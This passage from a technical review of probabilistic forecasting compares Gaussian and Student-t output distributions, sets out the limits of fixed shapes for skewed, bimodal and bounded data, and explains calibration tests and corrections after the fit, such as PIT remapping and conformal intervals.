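A later and larger study, *Evaluating Uncertainty Calibration in Probabilistic Time Series Foundation Models* (November 2026), covers 14 models and 55 dataset configurations, mostly with the same nine quantiles. For four models, it adds the 1%, 5%, 95% and 99% quantiles. Two of the four models, Moirai-Base and Chronos-2, had an average coverage error of 0.010 at the 1% quantile, and the paper concludes that results from the central quantiles carry over to the tails. But an error of 0.010 is as large as the probability being forecast, so it could mean that outcomes fall below the 1% quantile twice as often as they should, or never. None of the 14 models has a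 plain Gaussian or a single Student-t head, so the study does not settle how those two compare in the tails.

### When a Student-t gives narrower intervals

Pourkamali-Anaraki (March 2025) argues in *Probabilistic Neural Networks (PNNs) with t-Distributed Outputs* that a Student-t head gives narrower prediction intervals than a Gaussian head while keeping proper coverage. The Student-t head outputs a centre, a scale (through an exponential) and the degrees of freedom ν (1 plus a softplus). The paper compares 90% intervals and counts a method as better if its intervals cover at least 90% of outcomes and are narrower on average.

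If the errors follow a Student-t distribution, we can calculate when this should happen. The table compares the correct interval with that of a Gaussian with the same standard deviation.

| Nominal level | ν = 3 | ν = 5 | ν = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 17% narrower | 5% narrower | 1% narrower |
| 95% | 6% narrower | 2% wider | 2% wider |
| 99% | 31% wider | 21% wider | 10% wider |

A Student-t can give narrower 90% intervals than a Gaussian, but only slightly narrower unless the tails are very heavy, and its 99% intervals have to be wider. The difference at 90% also arises because the Gaussian intervals cover more than 90% of outcomes. If two sets of intervals have the same centres and each has a constant width, the narrower set can't cover more outcomes than the wider one. To give narrower intervals at the same actual coverage, a Student-t head has to place its centres better, for instance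 by being less affected by outliers in training, or match its widths more closely to the inputs.

The results of the paper's first experiment are close to what theory predicts. The outcome is 2 + 3x plus Gaussian noise with standard deviation 0.5x, where x is between 0 and 5. A tenth of the points receive extra noise with three times that standard deviation. On 100 test points, the intervals from both heads covered 95% of outcomes, but the Student-t intervals were 18% narrower on average, with a width of 5.20 against 6.36 for the Gaussian.

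The reported saving is plausible given the known noise. If the ordinary noise has a standard deviation of 1, the noisier tenth has a variance of 1 + 9 = 10, and the overall variance is 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 10 = 1.9. A perfectly fitted Gaussian then has a 90% interval of ± 1.645 × √1.9 ≈ ± 2.27, which covers about 93% of outcomes. The interval that covers exactly 90% is ± 1.95, which is 14% narrower. However, 100 test points are too few to estimate coverage to better than a few percentage points.

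On real data, the reported gaps in interval width are far larger than heavy tails can explain. Pourkamali-Anaraki used 1,030 measurements of concrete strength, the energy loads of 768 simulated buildings and 10,000 records of student performance. The table shows some of the average widths of the 90% intervals. The concrete and energy figures are medians over 20 training runs, and the student figures are means over five-fold cross-validation.

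| Data | Range of outcomes | Network | Gaussian width | Student-t width |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concrete strength | 80.3 | 1 layer of 8 | 170.8 | 34.7 |
| Concrete strength | 80.3 | 1 layer of 32 | 130.4 | 18.9 |
| Energy load | 37.1 | 1 layer of 8 | 49.5 | 8.2 |
| Energy load | 37.1 | 1 layer of 32 | 15.6 | 5.9 |
| Student performance | 90 | 1 layer of 8 | 198.4 | 6.8 |
| Student performance | 90 | 3 layers of 32 | 9.0 | 7.0 |

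Several of these Gaussian networks can't have fit the data well. Outcomes confined to a range R have a standard deviation of at most R/2. A converged Gaussian's average variance should not exceed the variance of the outcomes, so its 90% intervals should average at most 2 × 1.645 × R/2 = 1.645R. This limit is 132 for concrete and 148 for student performance, but the smallest networks had widths of 171 and 198. One concrete network produced intervals reaching almost 1,000, although the outcomes never exceeded 83.

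On the student data, the smallest Gaussian network's wide intervals were fairly clearly due mostly to training rather than to the Gaussian shape. The smallest Student-t network covered 90.0% of outcomes with a width of 6.8, so its errors were small. Even with ν = 3, a well-fitted Gaussian with the same centres would need intervals only about 21% wider than that, but the smallest Gaussian network's were 29 times as wide. The largest Gaussian network, with the same data and the same assumption about shape, reached 89.6% coverage with a width of 9.0. All the networks had the same learning rate and 1,000 passes through the data, without much tuning, and a Gaussian head is more sensitive to such settings.

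Proper coverage is also less certain than claimed. On the concrete data, no method consistently reached 90% coverage. On the energy data, the Student-t's median coverage was between 88.3% and 89.9%, while the Gaussian's was consistently above 90%. On the student data, the Student-t covered between 89.6% and 95.7% of outcomes. On the same data, networks that forecast the 5% and 95% quantiles directly produced intervals nearly the same width as the Student-t's in most configurations, with coverage between 89.2% and 90.0%.

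Like the BiTCN results, the experiments support the Student-t as an output head that trains reliably with little tuning. They give much weaker evidence that heavy tails produce narrower intervals. The paper does not test the 99% level, where a Student-t that correctly describes heavy-tailed errors must give wider intervals.

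## What a fixed shape cannot represent

The extra parameter of a Student-t changes only the weight of its tails. Whatever the values of μ, s and ν, the density is symmetric around μ, has a single peak there and is positive for every number. Many forecast quantities are skewed, have two likely values or can't fall below zero. For these, more data brings the fit closer to the best available Student-t, but its shape is still wrong.

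### Skew

Suppose the outcome has an exponential distribution with mean 1, a rough model of a waiting time. The density is e⁻ʸ for positive y, highest at zero with a long upper tail. The standard deviation is also 1, so a well-trained Gaussian has a 95% interval from −0.96 to 2.96. The chance of an outcome above 2.96 is e^−2.96, or 5.2%, so the interval covers 94.8% of outcomes. But all the misses are above the interval, where only 2.5% of outcomes should be, and about a quarter of the interval lies below zero, where no outcome can fall.

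A Student-t is symmetric, so giving more probability to large outcomes also gives as much to outcomes equally far below its centre. With ν fixed at 3, the best fit to the exponential distribution has a centre of 0.74 and a scale of 0.61. Fitting ν as well gives a value a little below 3.

| | Exponential (true) | Gaussian | Student-t, ν = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% interval | 0.03 to 3.69 | −0.96 to 2.96 | −1.22 to 2.69 |
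| Outcomes above the interval | 2.5% | 5.2% | 6.8% |
| Outcomes below the interval | 2.5% | 0% | 0% |
| Forecast probability below zero | 0% | 16% | 16% |
| 0.1% quantile | 0.001 | −2.09 | −5.54 |
| 99.9% quantile | 6.91 | 4.09 | 7.01 |
| Expected log score | 1.00 | 1.42 | 1.30 |

When outcomes have a long upper tail, as under lognormal noise in the Bayesian-network experiments, the Student-t has a better log score than the Gaussian because it gives the tail less weight, which moves its centre towards the region where most outcomes fall. This also makes the upper end of its 95% interval less accurate than the Gaussian's. Its 99.9% quantile is nearly right, but its 0.1% quantile is far below the lowest possible outcome.

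Real solar power forecasts show the same problem, because a forecast of clear sky can be badly wrong in only one direction. *Post-processing of ensemble photovoltaic power forecasts with distributional and quantile regression methods* (Mayer, Baran and colleagues, 2025) compares seven ways of correcting day-ahead forecasts for seven Hungarian solar plants. Three used a Gaussian cut off at zero and at the plant's capacity, and four forecast 51 quantiles without assuming a shape. In a sample week in April, the Gaussian methods gave narrow intervals on mornings when the weather forecast was clear. The quantile methods' intervals reached much further down, allowing for unexpected cloud.

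### Two peaks

A machine draws either 0 or 100 units of power, each half the time, and the forecaster cannot predict which. The fitted Gaussian has a mean of 50 and a standard deviation of 50. It puts an 8% probability on a draw between 45 and 55, which never happens, and only 10% on a draw within 5 units of 0 or 100, even though every draw is 0 or 100. Its 95% interval, from −48 to 148, contains every outcome. A Student-t with ν = 3 does worse, with a 95% interval from −109 to 209. The outcomes have a kurtosis of only 1, so if ν were also fitted, it would grow until the Student-t became a Gaussian.

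If the machine runs only one hour in ten, the Gaussian's interval is −49 to 69 and misses every running hour. The scale of a Student-t with ν = 3 shrinks to the minimum allowed, because more than three-quarters of the values are identical. Each running hour is then an extreme outlier under the fitted distribution.

Giving the model an operating schedule would solve the problem, since each forecast would then have one peak, at 0 or at 100. As with heavy tails, the conditional distribution is the one that matters.

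Household electricity use is hard to predict because much of it depends on when someone switches on an oven or a kettle. *Short-Term Density Forecasting of Low-Voltage Load using Bernstein-Polynomial Normalizing Flows* (Arpogaus, Voss and colleagues, 2022) forecast the next day's use in half-hour steps for Irish homes with smart meters. The networks used each home's previous week as input, while the baseline used all households' past readings for the same time, with no information about the individual home. After training on 1,091 homes, the better of two networks with a Gaussian head had a log score of −104, worse than the baseline's −115 (lower is better). A network with a flexible density reached −142. The Gaussian network did beat the baseline on CRPS (1.66 against 1.89), so its forecasts were informative, but the Gaussian shape worsened the log score by more than the household's history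 improved it.

The number of peaks can also change over time. *Time Series Forecasting in the Presence of Explosive Bubbles* (Peignon, Rossi and Thomas, 2026) simulates series that stay near zero for long periods, then grow by about 11% a step and suddenly collapse. The distribution of the next value has one peak in calm periods and two during a bubble, one for further growth and one for a crash.

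In one setting with 10,000 test points, the forecast distribution had two peaks at 242 points for forecasts one step ahead and at 907 for forecasts three steps ahead. Boosted decision trees that forecast a single value had errors about four times as large at those points as elsewhere. A Gaussian or Student-t head could only widen its distribution there, which would put much of its probability between growth and crash, where outcomes are rare.

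### Bounds, zeros and counts

Rainfall can't be negative, and on many days it is exactly zero. Suppose 70% of days are dry and rainfall on the other days has an exponential distribution with mean 10 mm. The overall mean is 3 mm and the standard deviation is 7.1 mm, so the fitted Gaussian's 95% interval runs from −11 to 17 mm. This interval covers 94.5% of days, and again every miss is above it. The Gaussian gives 34% probability to negative rainfall and none to exactly zero, because a continuous density gives no probability to any single value.

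*Censoring* fixes much of this by moving all the probability below zero to exactly zero, so the centre μ can be negative. With μ = −8.3 mm and σ = 15.8 mm, a censored Gaussian has the correct mean and the correct chance of a dry day. Its 97.5% quantile is 22.6 mm, closer to the true 24.8 mm than the plain Gaussian's 17.0 mm. *Truncation* instead removes the probability below zero and rescales the rest, which suits quantities that are rarely exactly zero.

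According to Mayer and colleagues, weather forecasters usually choose a distribution family to suit the variable. They use a Gaussian for temperature, a truncated Gaussian or a lognormal for wind speed, and a censored skewed distribution for rain. Solar output has both a lower and an upper limit, so Mayer and colleagues censored the Gaussian at both ends. With μ = 0.9 and σ = 0.2, measured as shares of capacity, the censored Gaussian gives a 31% chance of exactly full output.

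Sales of slow-moving products are counts with many zeros, and shops need the upper quantiles to avoid running out. The usual choice is the negative binomial, a distribution over whole numbers whose variance can be much larger than its mean. It has only one peak, so it fits poorly if a product sells nothing on most days and about six units on the others. *Forecasting intermittent time series with Gaussian Processes and Tweedie likelihood* (2025) makes this objection and instead uses the Tweedie distribution, which combines a probability of exactly zero with a long-tailed density over positive values.

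*Intermittent time series forecasting* (Damato, Rubattu and colleagues, 2026) tested three such heads on more than 40,000 sales and supply series: the negative binomial, the Tweedie and a "hurdle" negative binomial, which sets the chance of zero separately. The Tweedie forecast the highest quantiles best. At lower quantiles the heads did not differ much, even though only two of them allow a second peak. For these data, allowing for zeros and a long upper tail probably matters more than allowing for two peaks.

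### Tail weight that changes

A model can forecast σ correctly for every occasion and still have the wrong tails if ν is constant. Suppose demand errors have a standard deviation of 300 MW all year, but follow a Student-t with ν = 4 in the winter half and ν = 30 in the summer half. A head with ν fixed at 8 has a 99% interval of ±872 MW, but the correct intervals are ±977 MW in winter and ±797 MW in summer. The head's intervals miss 1.5% of winter outcomes and 0.5% of summer ones, which averages to almost exactly the intended 1% over the year. A forecaster has to check the seasons separately to find the error.

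The same can happen with any input that affects how often extreme errors occur, such as a shortage of generating capacity in electricity prices. A head that outputs a new ν for each forecast could adapt to such changes, but half a year of daily errors is too little data to estimate ν well. If the seasons are known in advance, fitting one ν per season is more realistic than letting a network vary ν freely.

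### The forecast horizon

Tail weight also depends on how far ahead the forecast is. Suppose the error 20 steps ahead is the sum of 20 independent errors, each from a Student-t with ν = 5. Variances of independent errors add up. So do their fourth cumulants, where the fourth cumulant is the fourth central moment minus three times the squared variance. Excess kurtosis is the fourth cumulant k₄ divided by the squared variance, so for a sum of N errors it is

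$$\frac{N k_4}{(N\sigma^2)^2}=\frac{1}{N}\cdot\frac{k_4}{\sigma^4}$$

If one-step errors are independent and follow a Student-t distribution with ν = 5, each has excess kurtosis 6/(5 − 4) = 6, and the sum of 20 has 6/20 = 0.3. A Student-t with the same kurtosis needs 6/(ν − 4) = 0.3, which gives ν = 24. In general, if one-step errors have ν degrees of freedom, a Student-t matches the kurtosis of the sum of N errors when it has 4 + N(ν − 4) degrees of freedom. For ν = 5, that is 9 after five steps and 64 after sixty. Even with the correct variance, an output head with ν fixed at 5 would make the 99% interval at 20 steps about 17% too wide and the 99.9% interval nearly 50% too wide.

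A Student-t matched to the sum's kurtosis understates the far tail, where the sum still follows the same power law as a single error. With ν = 24, it gives a probability of about 1 in 1.1 million that the sum is more than six standard deviations above the centre. The probability that at least one of the 20 errors exceeds that threshold by itself is about 1 in 265,000.

Volatile days cluster in financial markets, so errors aren't independent, and their tails become lighter over longer horizons more slowly than those of independent errors. *Scaling and correlation in financial data* found that the kurtosis of market price changes falls more slowly than 1/N, the rate for a sum of N independent changes. *Statistical Consequences of Fat Tails* found that the kurtosis of S&P 500 returns was no lower over a month than over a day. When the same daily returns were shuffled, the kurtosis fell over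 longer horizons, as it would for independent returns, which points to clustering as the cause.

*Revisiting Cont's Stylized Facts for Modern Stock Markets* reports that the kurtosis of individual stocks ranges from a thousand to more than a million for single trades, but is below 10 for every stock over 2,500 trades. The formula 4 + N(ν − 4) is therefore a guide only when errors are close to independent. Otherwise, a forecaster needs to estimate ν at each horizon. *On a multi-timescale statistical feedback model for volatility fluctuations* does this for simulated returns with clustered volatility and finds that a Student-t fits acceptably at every time scale if ν changes with the time scale.

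Models that simulate one step at a time, such as DeepAR and Lag-Llama, need the correct ν only for the next step. Their forecasts further ahead will have accurate tails only if the model widens its next-step distribution after drawing a large shock, just as real volatility rises after one.

Even a correct distribution for each time step does not determine the distribution of their total. *Foundation Model Forecasts* (Perez-Diaz, Loach and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a five-day financial loss. If each of two days has a standard deviation of 1, the standard deviation of their total is 2 when the days are perfectly correlated, about 1.41 when they are independent and 0 when they always cancel out.

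### The case for a fixed shape

When data are scarce, assuming the wrong shape can still give better estimates than assuming no shape. Suppose the grid operator wants the 99% quantile of demand errors. It can fit a Gaussian to past errors and use the Gaussian's 99% quantile, or it can use the 99% quantile of the past errors directly. The table gives the root-mean-square error of each method in MW, calculated from large-sample formulas for independent demand errors with a standard deviation of 300 MW.

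| Past errors | True Gaussian: fitted Gaussian | True Gaussian: direct quantile | True Student-t, ν = 5: fitted Gaussian | True Student-t, ν = 5: direct quantile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 250 | 37 | 71 | 106 | 134 |
| 1,000 | 18 | 35 | 90 | 67 |
| 8,760 | 6 | 12 | 85 | 23 |

When the errors are Gaussian, the fitted Gaussian needs only about a quarter as much data as the direct estimate for the same precision. When they follow a Student-t with ν = 5, the fitted Gaussian's quantile is 84 MW too low however much data there is. But the direct estimate depends on so few large errors that the Gaussian is still the better choice with fewer than about 500 past errors. Flexible outputs in neural networks have the same weakness as the direct estimate. The Bernstein quantile network builds its quantile function from polynomials, and *Machine learning methods for postprocessing ensemble forecasts of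 wind gusts* (2021) notes that raising their degree makes the forecast more flexible but increases its estimation variance.

A fixed shape also assigns a density to every possible outcome, including outcomes larger than any in the data. The direct method can't produce a value above the largest past error. *Moment Martingale Posteriors for Semiparametric Predictive Bayes* (2025) mixes a parametric distribution with the observed data for this reason, and the parametric part makes the estimates more stable in small samples. Perez-Diaz and colleagues warn that a model trained on the 10% to 90% quantiles can't reliably forecast the 1% or 99% quantile without retraining.

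The extended tail is an assumption, though. In the demand example, the 99.9% quantile is 927 MW above the centre for a Gaussian and 1,369 MW for a Student-t with ν = 5. A few hundred errors include at most one or two that large, so the estimated quantile depends mostly on the choice of family.

Perez-Diaz and colleagues accept that the correct family gives the most efficient estimates, but note that a wrong family loses this advantage. They find it hard to justify one family for a foundation model that has to forecast any kind of series. Their argument is weaker for a model of a single well-understood quantity. *Forecasting threshold exceedance of atmospheric variables at a specific location* (2026) found similar scores for three-parameter families based on the lognormal, inverse-Gaussian and Weibull distributions. If a family captures the main features of the data, its exact formula may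 matter little. The paper warns that this is not a general rule and that an unsuitable family could do much worse.

Mayer and colleagues' solar forecasts provide a direct test, with four years of quarter-hourly output for each plant. The table shows the forecasts' scores as percentages of average output.

| Method | CRPS (lower is better) | Calibration error (lower is better) | Resolution, related to sharpness (higher is better) |
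|---|---|---|---|
| Censored Gaussian, two regression versions | 18.95–18.96 | 1.53–1.66 | 32.40–32.54 |
| Censored Gaussian, neural network | 18.58 | 1.97 | 33.22 |
| Quantiles, linear regression | 18.65 | 0.46 | 31.64 |
| Quantiles, three neural networks | 18.18–18.20 | 0.44–0.83 | 32.09–32.48 |

The quantile networks performed best, and most of their advantage was in calibration. Their CRPS was only about 2% lower than the Gaussian network's, and part of that gap may come from tuning. Mayer and colleagues searched 100 combinations of settings for each quantile network at each plant, but gave the Gaussian network one fixed design. They suggest that fixed shapes may do better when less data is available.

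The household electricity study tested that suggestion by varying the amount of data. The table gives the average quantile loss (lower is better) on later data from homes outside the training set. Each figure is for the better of two network designs.

| Output | Trained on 363 homes | Trained on 1,091 homes |
|---|---|---|
| Gaussian | 1.724 | 1.641 |
| 99 quantiles | 1.625 | 1.393 |
| Flexible density | 1.479 | 1.411 |

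The quantile output gained most from extra data. With the simpler network design and 363 homes, it converged in only two of ten runs. The Gaussian was more stable at that size but did not have the best score at either size. With the smallest training sets, the quantile output failed, and so did the Gaussian despite having only two outputs per forecast, perhaps because its network still had more than 350,000 parameters. The flexible density did well at both sizes, which Arpogaus and colleagues attribute to its smoothness and to its having 20 outputs per forecast instead of 99.

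*Aggregating Distribution Forecasts from Deep Ensembles* (Schulz, Köhler and Lerch, 2026) compares ways of averaging several networks' forecasts on twelve datasets. It uses Gaussian, Bernstein-quantile and histogram outputs but does not rank them. Averaging the means and standard deviations of Gaussian forecasts gives another Gaussian, so it can't add skew or a second peak. Averaging the densities can add either. For example, averaging the densities of two Gaussians centred at 7 and 10, each with a standard deviation of 1, gives a distribution with two peaks.

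A Bernstein forecast is more flexible, but it has a lowest and a highest possible value, so it gives no probability to anything outside that range. On one dataset of about 8,000 examples, averaging the networks' quantiles corrected the calibration of the Gaussian and histogram forecasts but not that of the Bernstein forecasts.

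## Checking calibration and correcting it after the fit

A wrong output distribution leaves a regular pattern in past forecasts and their outcomes that a forecaster can look for without knowing the true distribution. The forecasts should come from a period outside the training data. If the checks find a fault, several methods can correct the forecasts without choosing a new output distribution, but all of them have little data to work with in the far tails.

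### Coverage by level and by side

The simplest check is to count how many outcomes fell inside the central intervals at several levels, such as 50%, 80%, 95% and 99%. One level is not enough because a Gaussian fitted to Student-t errors with ν = 5 has almost correct coverage at 95% but not at 50% or 99%. The forecaster should also count the misses above and below each interval separately, because they can all fall on one side when outcomes are skewed.

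Small samples can hide real faults. Suppose an event, such as a miss, should happen at a rate p₀ but really happens at a rate p₁. A one-sided test at the 5% level detects the difference with 80% probability if the number of independent forecasts is about

$$n=\left(\frac{1.645\sqrt{p_0(1-p_0)}+0.842\sqrt{p_1(1-p_1)}}{p_1-p_0}\right)^2$$

where 1.645 and 0.842 are the 95% and 80% quantiles of a standard Gaussian. When errors have ν = 5, the Gaussian's 99% interval misses 2.1% of outcomes instead of 1%, and the formula gives about 700 forecasts, or nearly two years of daily ones. Its 50% interval covers 57.6% of outcomes, and about 260 forecasts are enough to show that.

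Too much coverage in the middle of the distribution is therefore the quickest evidence of heavy tails, but a σ that is too large also causes it. The 99% interval distinguishes the two causes, because it has too many misses if the tails are heavy and too few if σ is too large.

### The PIT histogram

The *probability integral transform* (PIT) checks calibration at every level at once. It is the forecast's cumulative probability at the outcome, u = F(y). With the Gaussian demand forecast, an outcome of 8,384 MW has a PIT of 0.9. If the forecasts are calibrated, the PITs are uniform between 0 and 1, so a histogram of them with equal bins should be flat apart from random variation. Forecasts that are too narrow give a U shape, because too many PITs are near 0 or 1. Forecasts that are too wide give a hump in the middle, and forecasts centred too low give bars that rise to the right.

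A Gaussian with the correct variance gives a less familiar shape when the errors are heavy-tailed. The table shows it for ν = 5.

| Where the outcome falls | Gaussian probability | Actual share | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inside the 50% interval | 50% | 57.6% | 1.15 |
| Between the 50% and 90% intervals | 40% | 33.7% | 0.84 |
| Between the 90% and 95% intervals | 5% | 3.5% | 0.7 |
| Between the 95% and 99% intervals | 4% | 3.2% | 0.8 |
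| Between the 99% and 99.9% intervals | 0.9% | 1.3% | 1.4 |
| Outside the 99.9% interval | 0.1% | 0.8% | 8 |

A histogram with 20 equal bins would not show the fault in the tails. Each end bin holds all the outcomes beyond one end of the 90% interval, and these are 4.4% of outcomes instead of 5%. The end bins are therefore 13% below the uniform level, and the histogram looks much like that of a forecast that is too wide. Reducing σ in response would make the far tails worse.

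The end bins rise above the uniform level only if there are more than about 34 bins. With 100 bins, each end bin holds 1.5% of outcomes. For 1,000 forecasts that is 15 outcomes, compared with 10 ± 3 for a calibrated forecast, so the evidence of miscalibration is still weak. Using wide bins in the middle and a few narrow ones at the ends works better.

The PIT needs an adjustment when a forecast gives a single value positive probability, as a censored Gaussian does for zero rainfall. *Tail calibration of probabilistic forecasts* (Allen, Koh and colleagues, 2024) describes the usual adjustment, which is to draw the PIT at random from the range of cumulative probability that the value covers. If the forecast gives a 70% chance of no rain, a dry day gets a random PIT between 0 and 0.7.

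### Tests on interval misses

Banks and their regulators have long had to decide whether a risk model has too many misses, and Kupiec (1995), in *Techniques for verifying the accuracy of risk measurement models*, gave the standard test. Suppose m of n outcomes miss an interval that should miss a share p. As *Quantitative Methods in Finance* sets it out, the test compares the likelihood of m misses at the nominal rate with their likelihood at the observed rate:

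$$LR=-2\log\frac{(1-p)^{n-m}\,p^{m}}{(1-m/n)^{n-m}\,(m/n)^{m}}$$

If the misses are independent and the nominal rate is right, LR follows a chi-square distribution with one degree of freedom in large samples, so the test rejects the forecasts at the 5% level when LR exceeds 3.84.

With 365 daily forecasts and a 99% interval, the expected number of misses is 3.65. Eight misses give LR = 3.9, just enough to reject, while seven give 2.4. Any count from one to seven passes the test. A Gaussian whose interval really misses 2.1% of outcomes would have eight or more misses, and so be rejected, in only about half of all years.

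Kupiec's test doesn't depend on the order of the misses. Christoffersen (1998), in *Evaluating Interval Forecasts*, objected that most of the literature assumed a constant error variance and tested only the overall rate. If the variance changes and the forecast doesn't account for it, the misses come in clusters even when their total is right. The independence test based on Christoffersen's work estimates one miss rate for days that follow a miss and another for days that follow a hit, then compares the likelihood of this two-rate model with that of a single-rate model.

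Suppose 18 of 365 daily outcomes miss their 95% intervals, close to the expected 18.25. If 6 of the 18 come the day after another miss, the miss rate is 33% after a miss and 3.5% after a hit. The likelihood-ratio statistic for independence is 16, far above the 5% critical value of 3.84. Kupiec's test would not detect this clustering because it uses only the total number of misses.

The two statistics are independent in large samples, according to *Tail Risk Analysis for Financial Time Series* (2024), so a forecaster can add them and compare the sum with 5.99, the 5% threshold of a chi-square distribution with two degrees of freedom. This combined test can disagree with running the two tests separately, because the separate thresholds of 3.84 add up to 7.68, not 5.99. *GARCH-UGH* (2021) wrongly treats the two procedures as exactly equivalent, on the grounds that the thresholds add up.

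*Peter Christoffersen and Forecast Evaluation* (Diebold, 2018) notes that the independence requirement applies only to forecasts one step ahead. A grid operator who forecasts all 24 hours of tomorrow at once should expect runs of misses, because unexpected weather affects many hours and the previous day's forecasts could not have allowed for it. Testing each hour of the day as its own daily series avoids the problem.

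Both tests use a single interval. *Multinomial VaR Backtests* (2016) tests several tail levels together. *Spectral backtests of forecast distributions with application to risk management* (2017) gives a general framework for tests on PITs that includes Kupiec's test as a special case.

### Faults that cancel between groups

Individual forecasts can be wrong even when the PIT histogram is uniform. Allen and colleagues give the example of an "unfocused forecaster". Each day the outcome is Gaussian with standard deviation 1 around a known mean. The forecaster averages the correct density with a copy of it shifted by 1, up or down according to a coin toss. The mean of every forecast is therefore off by half a unit. But the PITs are too low when the shift is up and too high when it is down, and these errors cancel exactly, so the PITs are uniform overall.

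The practical remedy is to repeat the checks within groups, such as seasons, hours of the day, or forecasts with small or large σ. The groups must depend only on information available before the outcome. Grouping by outcome would make even perfect forecasts look biased, because high outcomes mostly fall above their forecast medians.

Checking calibration separately for each group takes much more data. If it takes 260 independent forecasts to detect that coverage is 57.6% instead of 50%, checking each calendar month separately takes over 3,000, or more than eight years of daily forecasts. Testing 20 calibrated groups at the 5% level also gives one false alarm on average, so a single failing group is weak evidence of miscalibration.

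### How often and by how much

Many decisions depend on a threshold, such as the demand that the available power stations can meet. *Tail calibration* checks the forecasts above such a threshold t, and Allen and colleagues divide it into two conditions. *Occurrence* requires that the share of outcomes above t equals the average forecast probability of passing t. *Severity* concerns how far the outcomes go once they have passed it. For each outcome above t, the forecaster computes

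$$z=\frac{F(y)-F(t)}{1-F(t)}$$

which is the PIT within the part of the forecast above t. These *excess PITs* should be uniform between 0 and 1.

The Gaussian demand forecast can meet the first condition almost exactly and fail the second. If the true errors follow a Student-t distribution with ν = 5, the Gaussian gives a 2.3% chance of passing a threshold of 8,600 MW, two standard deviations above the centre, and the true chance is 2.5%. The Gaussian also implies that 6% of the evenings that pass this threshold will pass 8,900 MW, but 24% will. About 29% of the excess PITs are above 0.9, instead of the 10% expected from a calibrated forecast.

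Neither condition is enough by itself. A forecast that halves every true probability beyond t has the right severity but the wrong occurrence. Allen and colleagues give an example of the opposite case, in which the outcome follows an exponential distribution with a random rate, and the forecaster uses a rate drawn separately from the same distribution of rates. The average forecast probability of passing any threshold is then correct. But very large outcomes happen when the true rate is small, and the forecaster's rate is usually not small then, so the forecasts badly understate how far outcomes will exceed a high threshold.

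Severity is the harder condition to check. Risk managers measure it by *expected shortfall*, the average loss on days when the loss exceeds a given quantile. *On E-Backtesting* (2026) simulated Student-t losses with ν = 5 and forecasts that had the 95% quantile right but the expected shortfall 10% too low. Its tests needed about 1,700 to 3,800 observations for 80% power, depending on the evidence threshold for rejection. At one observation per trading day, that is about 7 to 15 years.

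### Remapping forecasts through their PITs

Once a forecaster has a record of PITs, the same record can correct later forecasts. Let R(u) be the share of past PITs at or below u. The corrected forecast is

$$F_{\text{new}}(y)=R\bigl(F(y)\bigr)$$

If 57.6% of past PITs fell between 0.25 and 0.75, the corrected forecast gives 57.6% probability to the range between the original forecast's 25% and 75% quantiles. In the demand example with ν = 5 and plenty of data, the corrected 99% quantile is the original Gaussian's 99.54% quantile, which moves it from 698 MW above the centre to the correct 782 MW. The method leaves the trained model unchanged and needs only its cumulative probabilities. With enough data, the corrected PITs are uniform on average, as long as future forecasts have the same faults as past ones.

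Dheur and Ben Taieb (2023), in *A Large-Scale Study of Probabilistic Calibration in Neural Network Regression*, compared remapping with other corrections on 57 datasets, keeping 15% of each dataset for the correction. The base networks forecast either a mixture of three Gaussians or 64 quantiles. Methods applied after training gave significantly better calibration than penalties added during training, but usually a worse CRPS, partly because the researchers chose the size of each penalty so that it could not raise the CRPS much.

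The plain version of R is a step function with one step per past PIT, so the corrected forecast has no density and no usable log score. Joining the steps with straight lines gives a density, but Dheur and Ben Taieb found that it made the log score much worse. A smoothed version avoided most of that loss.

Remapping has two serious limits. A single map R applies to every forecast, so it can't correct faults that cancel between groups. For the unfocused forecaster, the PITs are already uniform, so R(u) equals u and nothing changes. The map also contains no information beyond the largest past PIT. The staircase version gives no probability to the region above it. The straight-line version gives that region a probability of 1/(n+1), where n is the number of past PITs, but distributes it in the same proportions as the original forecast, so a Gaussian's far tail keeps its Gaussian shape.

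### A different map for each storm

To correct faults that depend on the situation, the map itself has to depend on the inputs. Cucuzzella, Izbicki and Lee (2026), in *Trustworthy Predictive Distributions for Tail Events with Semiparametric Diagnostic Transport Maps*, do this by predicting the distribution of the PIT from the inputs x. A map that could take any form for each x would need many past cases that were both similar to x and in the tail, so they restrict it to a formula with two parameters, the Kumaraswamy distribution:

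$$G(u)=1-(1-u^a)^b$$

A neural network computes a and b from the inputs. When both are 1, the forecast does not change.

They tested the method on the US National Hurricane Center's forecasts of hurricane wind speed 24 hours ahead. The base forecast was a Gaussian centred on the official forecast, with a standard deviation equal to the ten-year average error. The inputs were 13 environmental measures, such as humidity and wind shear, and the storm's intensity, each at three times over the previous 12 hours. They trained the network on 2,395 sequences from 171 Atlantic storms between 2000 and 2015, and tested it on 1,274 sequences from 95 storms between 2016 and 2022. Sequences from the same storm resemble each other, so the number of storms better indicates how much data there was.

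The overall improvement was small. The CRPS fell from 6.72 to 6.65, and the root-mean-square error of the central forecast fell from 12.11 to 12.05 knots. A map without the two-parameter restriction raised that error to 12.96 knots, which supports using a restricted map when data are limited.

The largest gain was in a version of the CRPS that counts only the region above the 95th percentile of the forecast errors. This score fell from 0.28 to 0.23 overall, and from 0.52 to 0.43 for the strongest storms, categories 3 to 5. The paper reports a 20.9% improvement for the strongest storms, but those two scores imply 17%.

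This probably does not show better forecasts of extreme winds. The study scores distributions of the forecast error, for which the true value is 0 by construction. If the 95th percentile is above 0, the outcome never falls in the region the tail score covers, and the score improves whenever a forecast puts less probability on winds far above what occurred. Consistent with this, storms that strengthened rapidly had a low tail score (0.20) and those that weakened rapidly a high one (0.85), although the ordinary CRPS was worse for the storms that strengthened.

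The two-parameter formula is also a poor match for the miscalibration that comes from fitting a Gaussian to heavy-tailed data. In that case the PIT density has a hump in the middle, a dip on each side and a rise at both ends. The Kumaraswamy density can have at most one peak or one dip between 0 and 1, so it can correct the middle or the ends, but not both.

### Intervals sized from past errors

*Conformal prediction* replaces the quantiles of an assumed distribution with the ranked errors of past forecasts. The forecaster sets aside n past cases that the model did not train on and gives each a score, such as |y − μ|/σ. To get an interval with coverage 1 − α, the forecaster takes the score with rank

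$$k=\lceil (n+1)(1-\alpha)\rceil$$

counting from the smallest, where the brackets mean rounding up. The interval for the next outcome is μ plus or minus σ times that score. With 365 past cases, the 95% interval uses the 348th smallest score in place of the Gaussian's 1.96, and the 99% interval uses the third largest.

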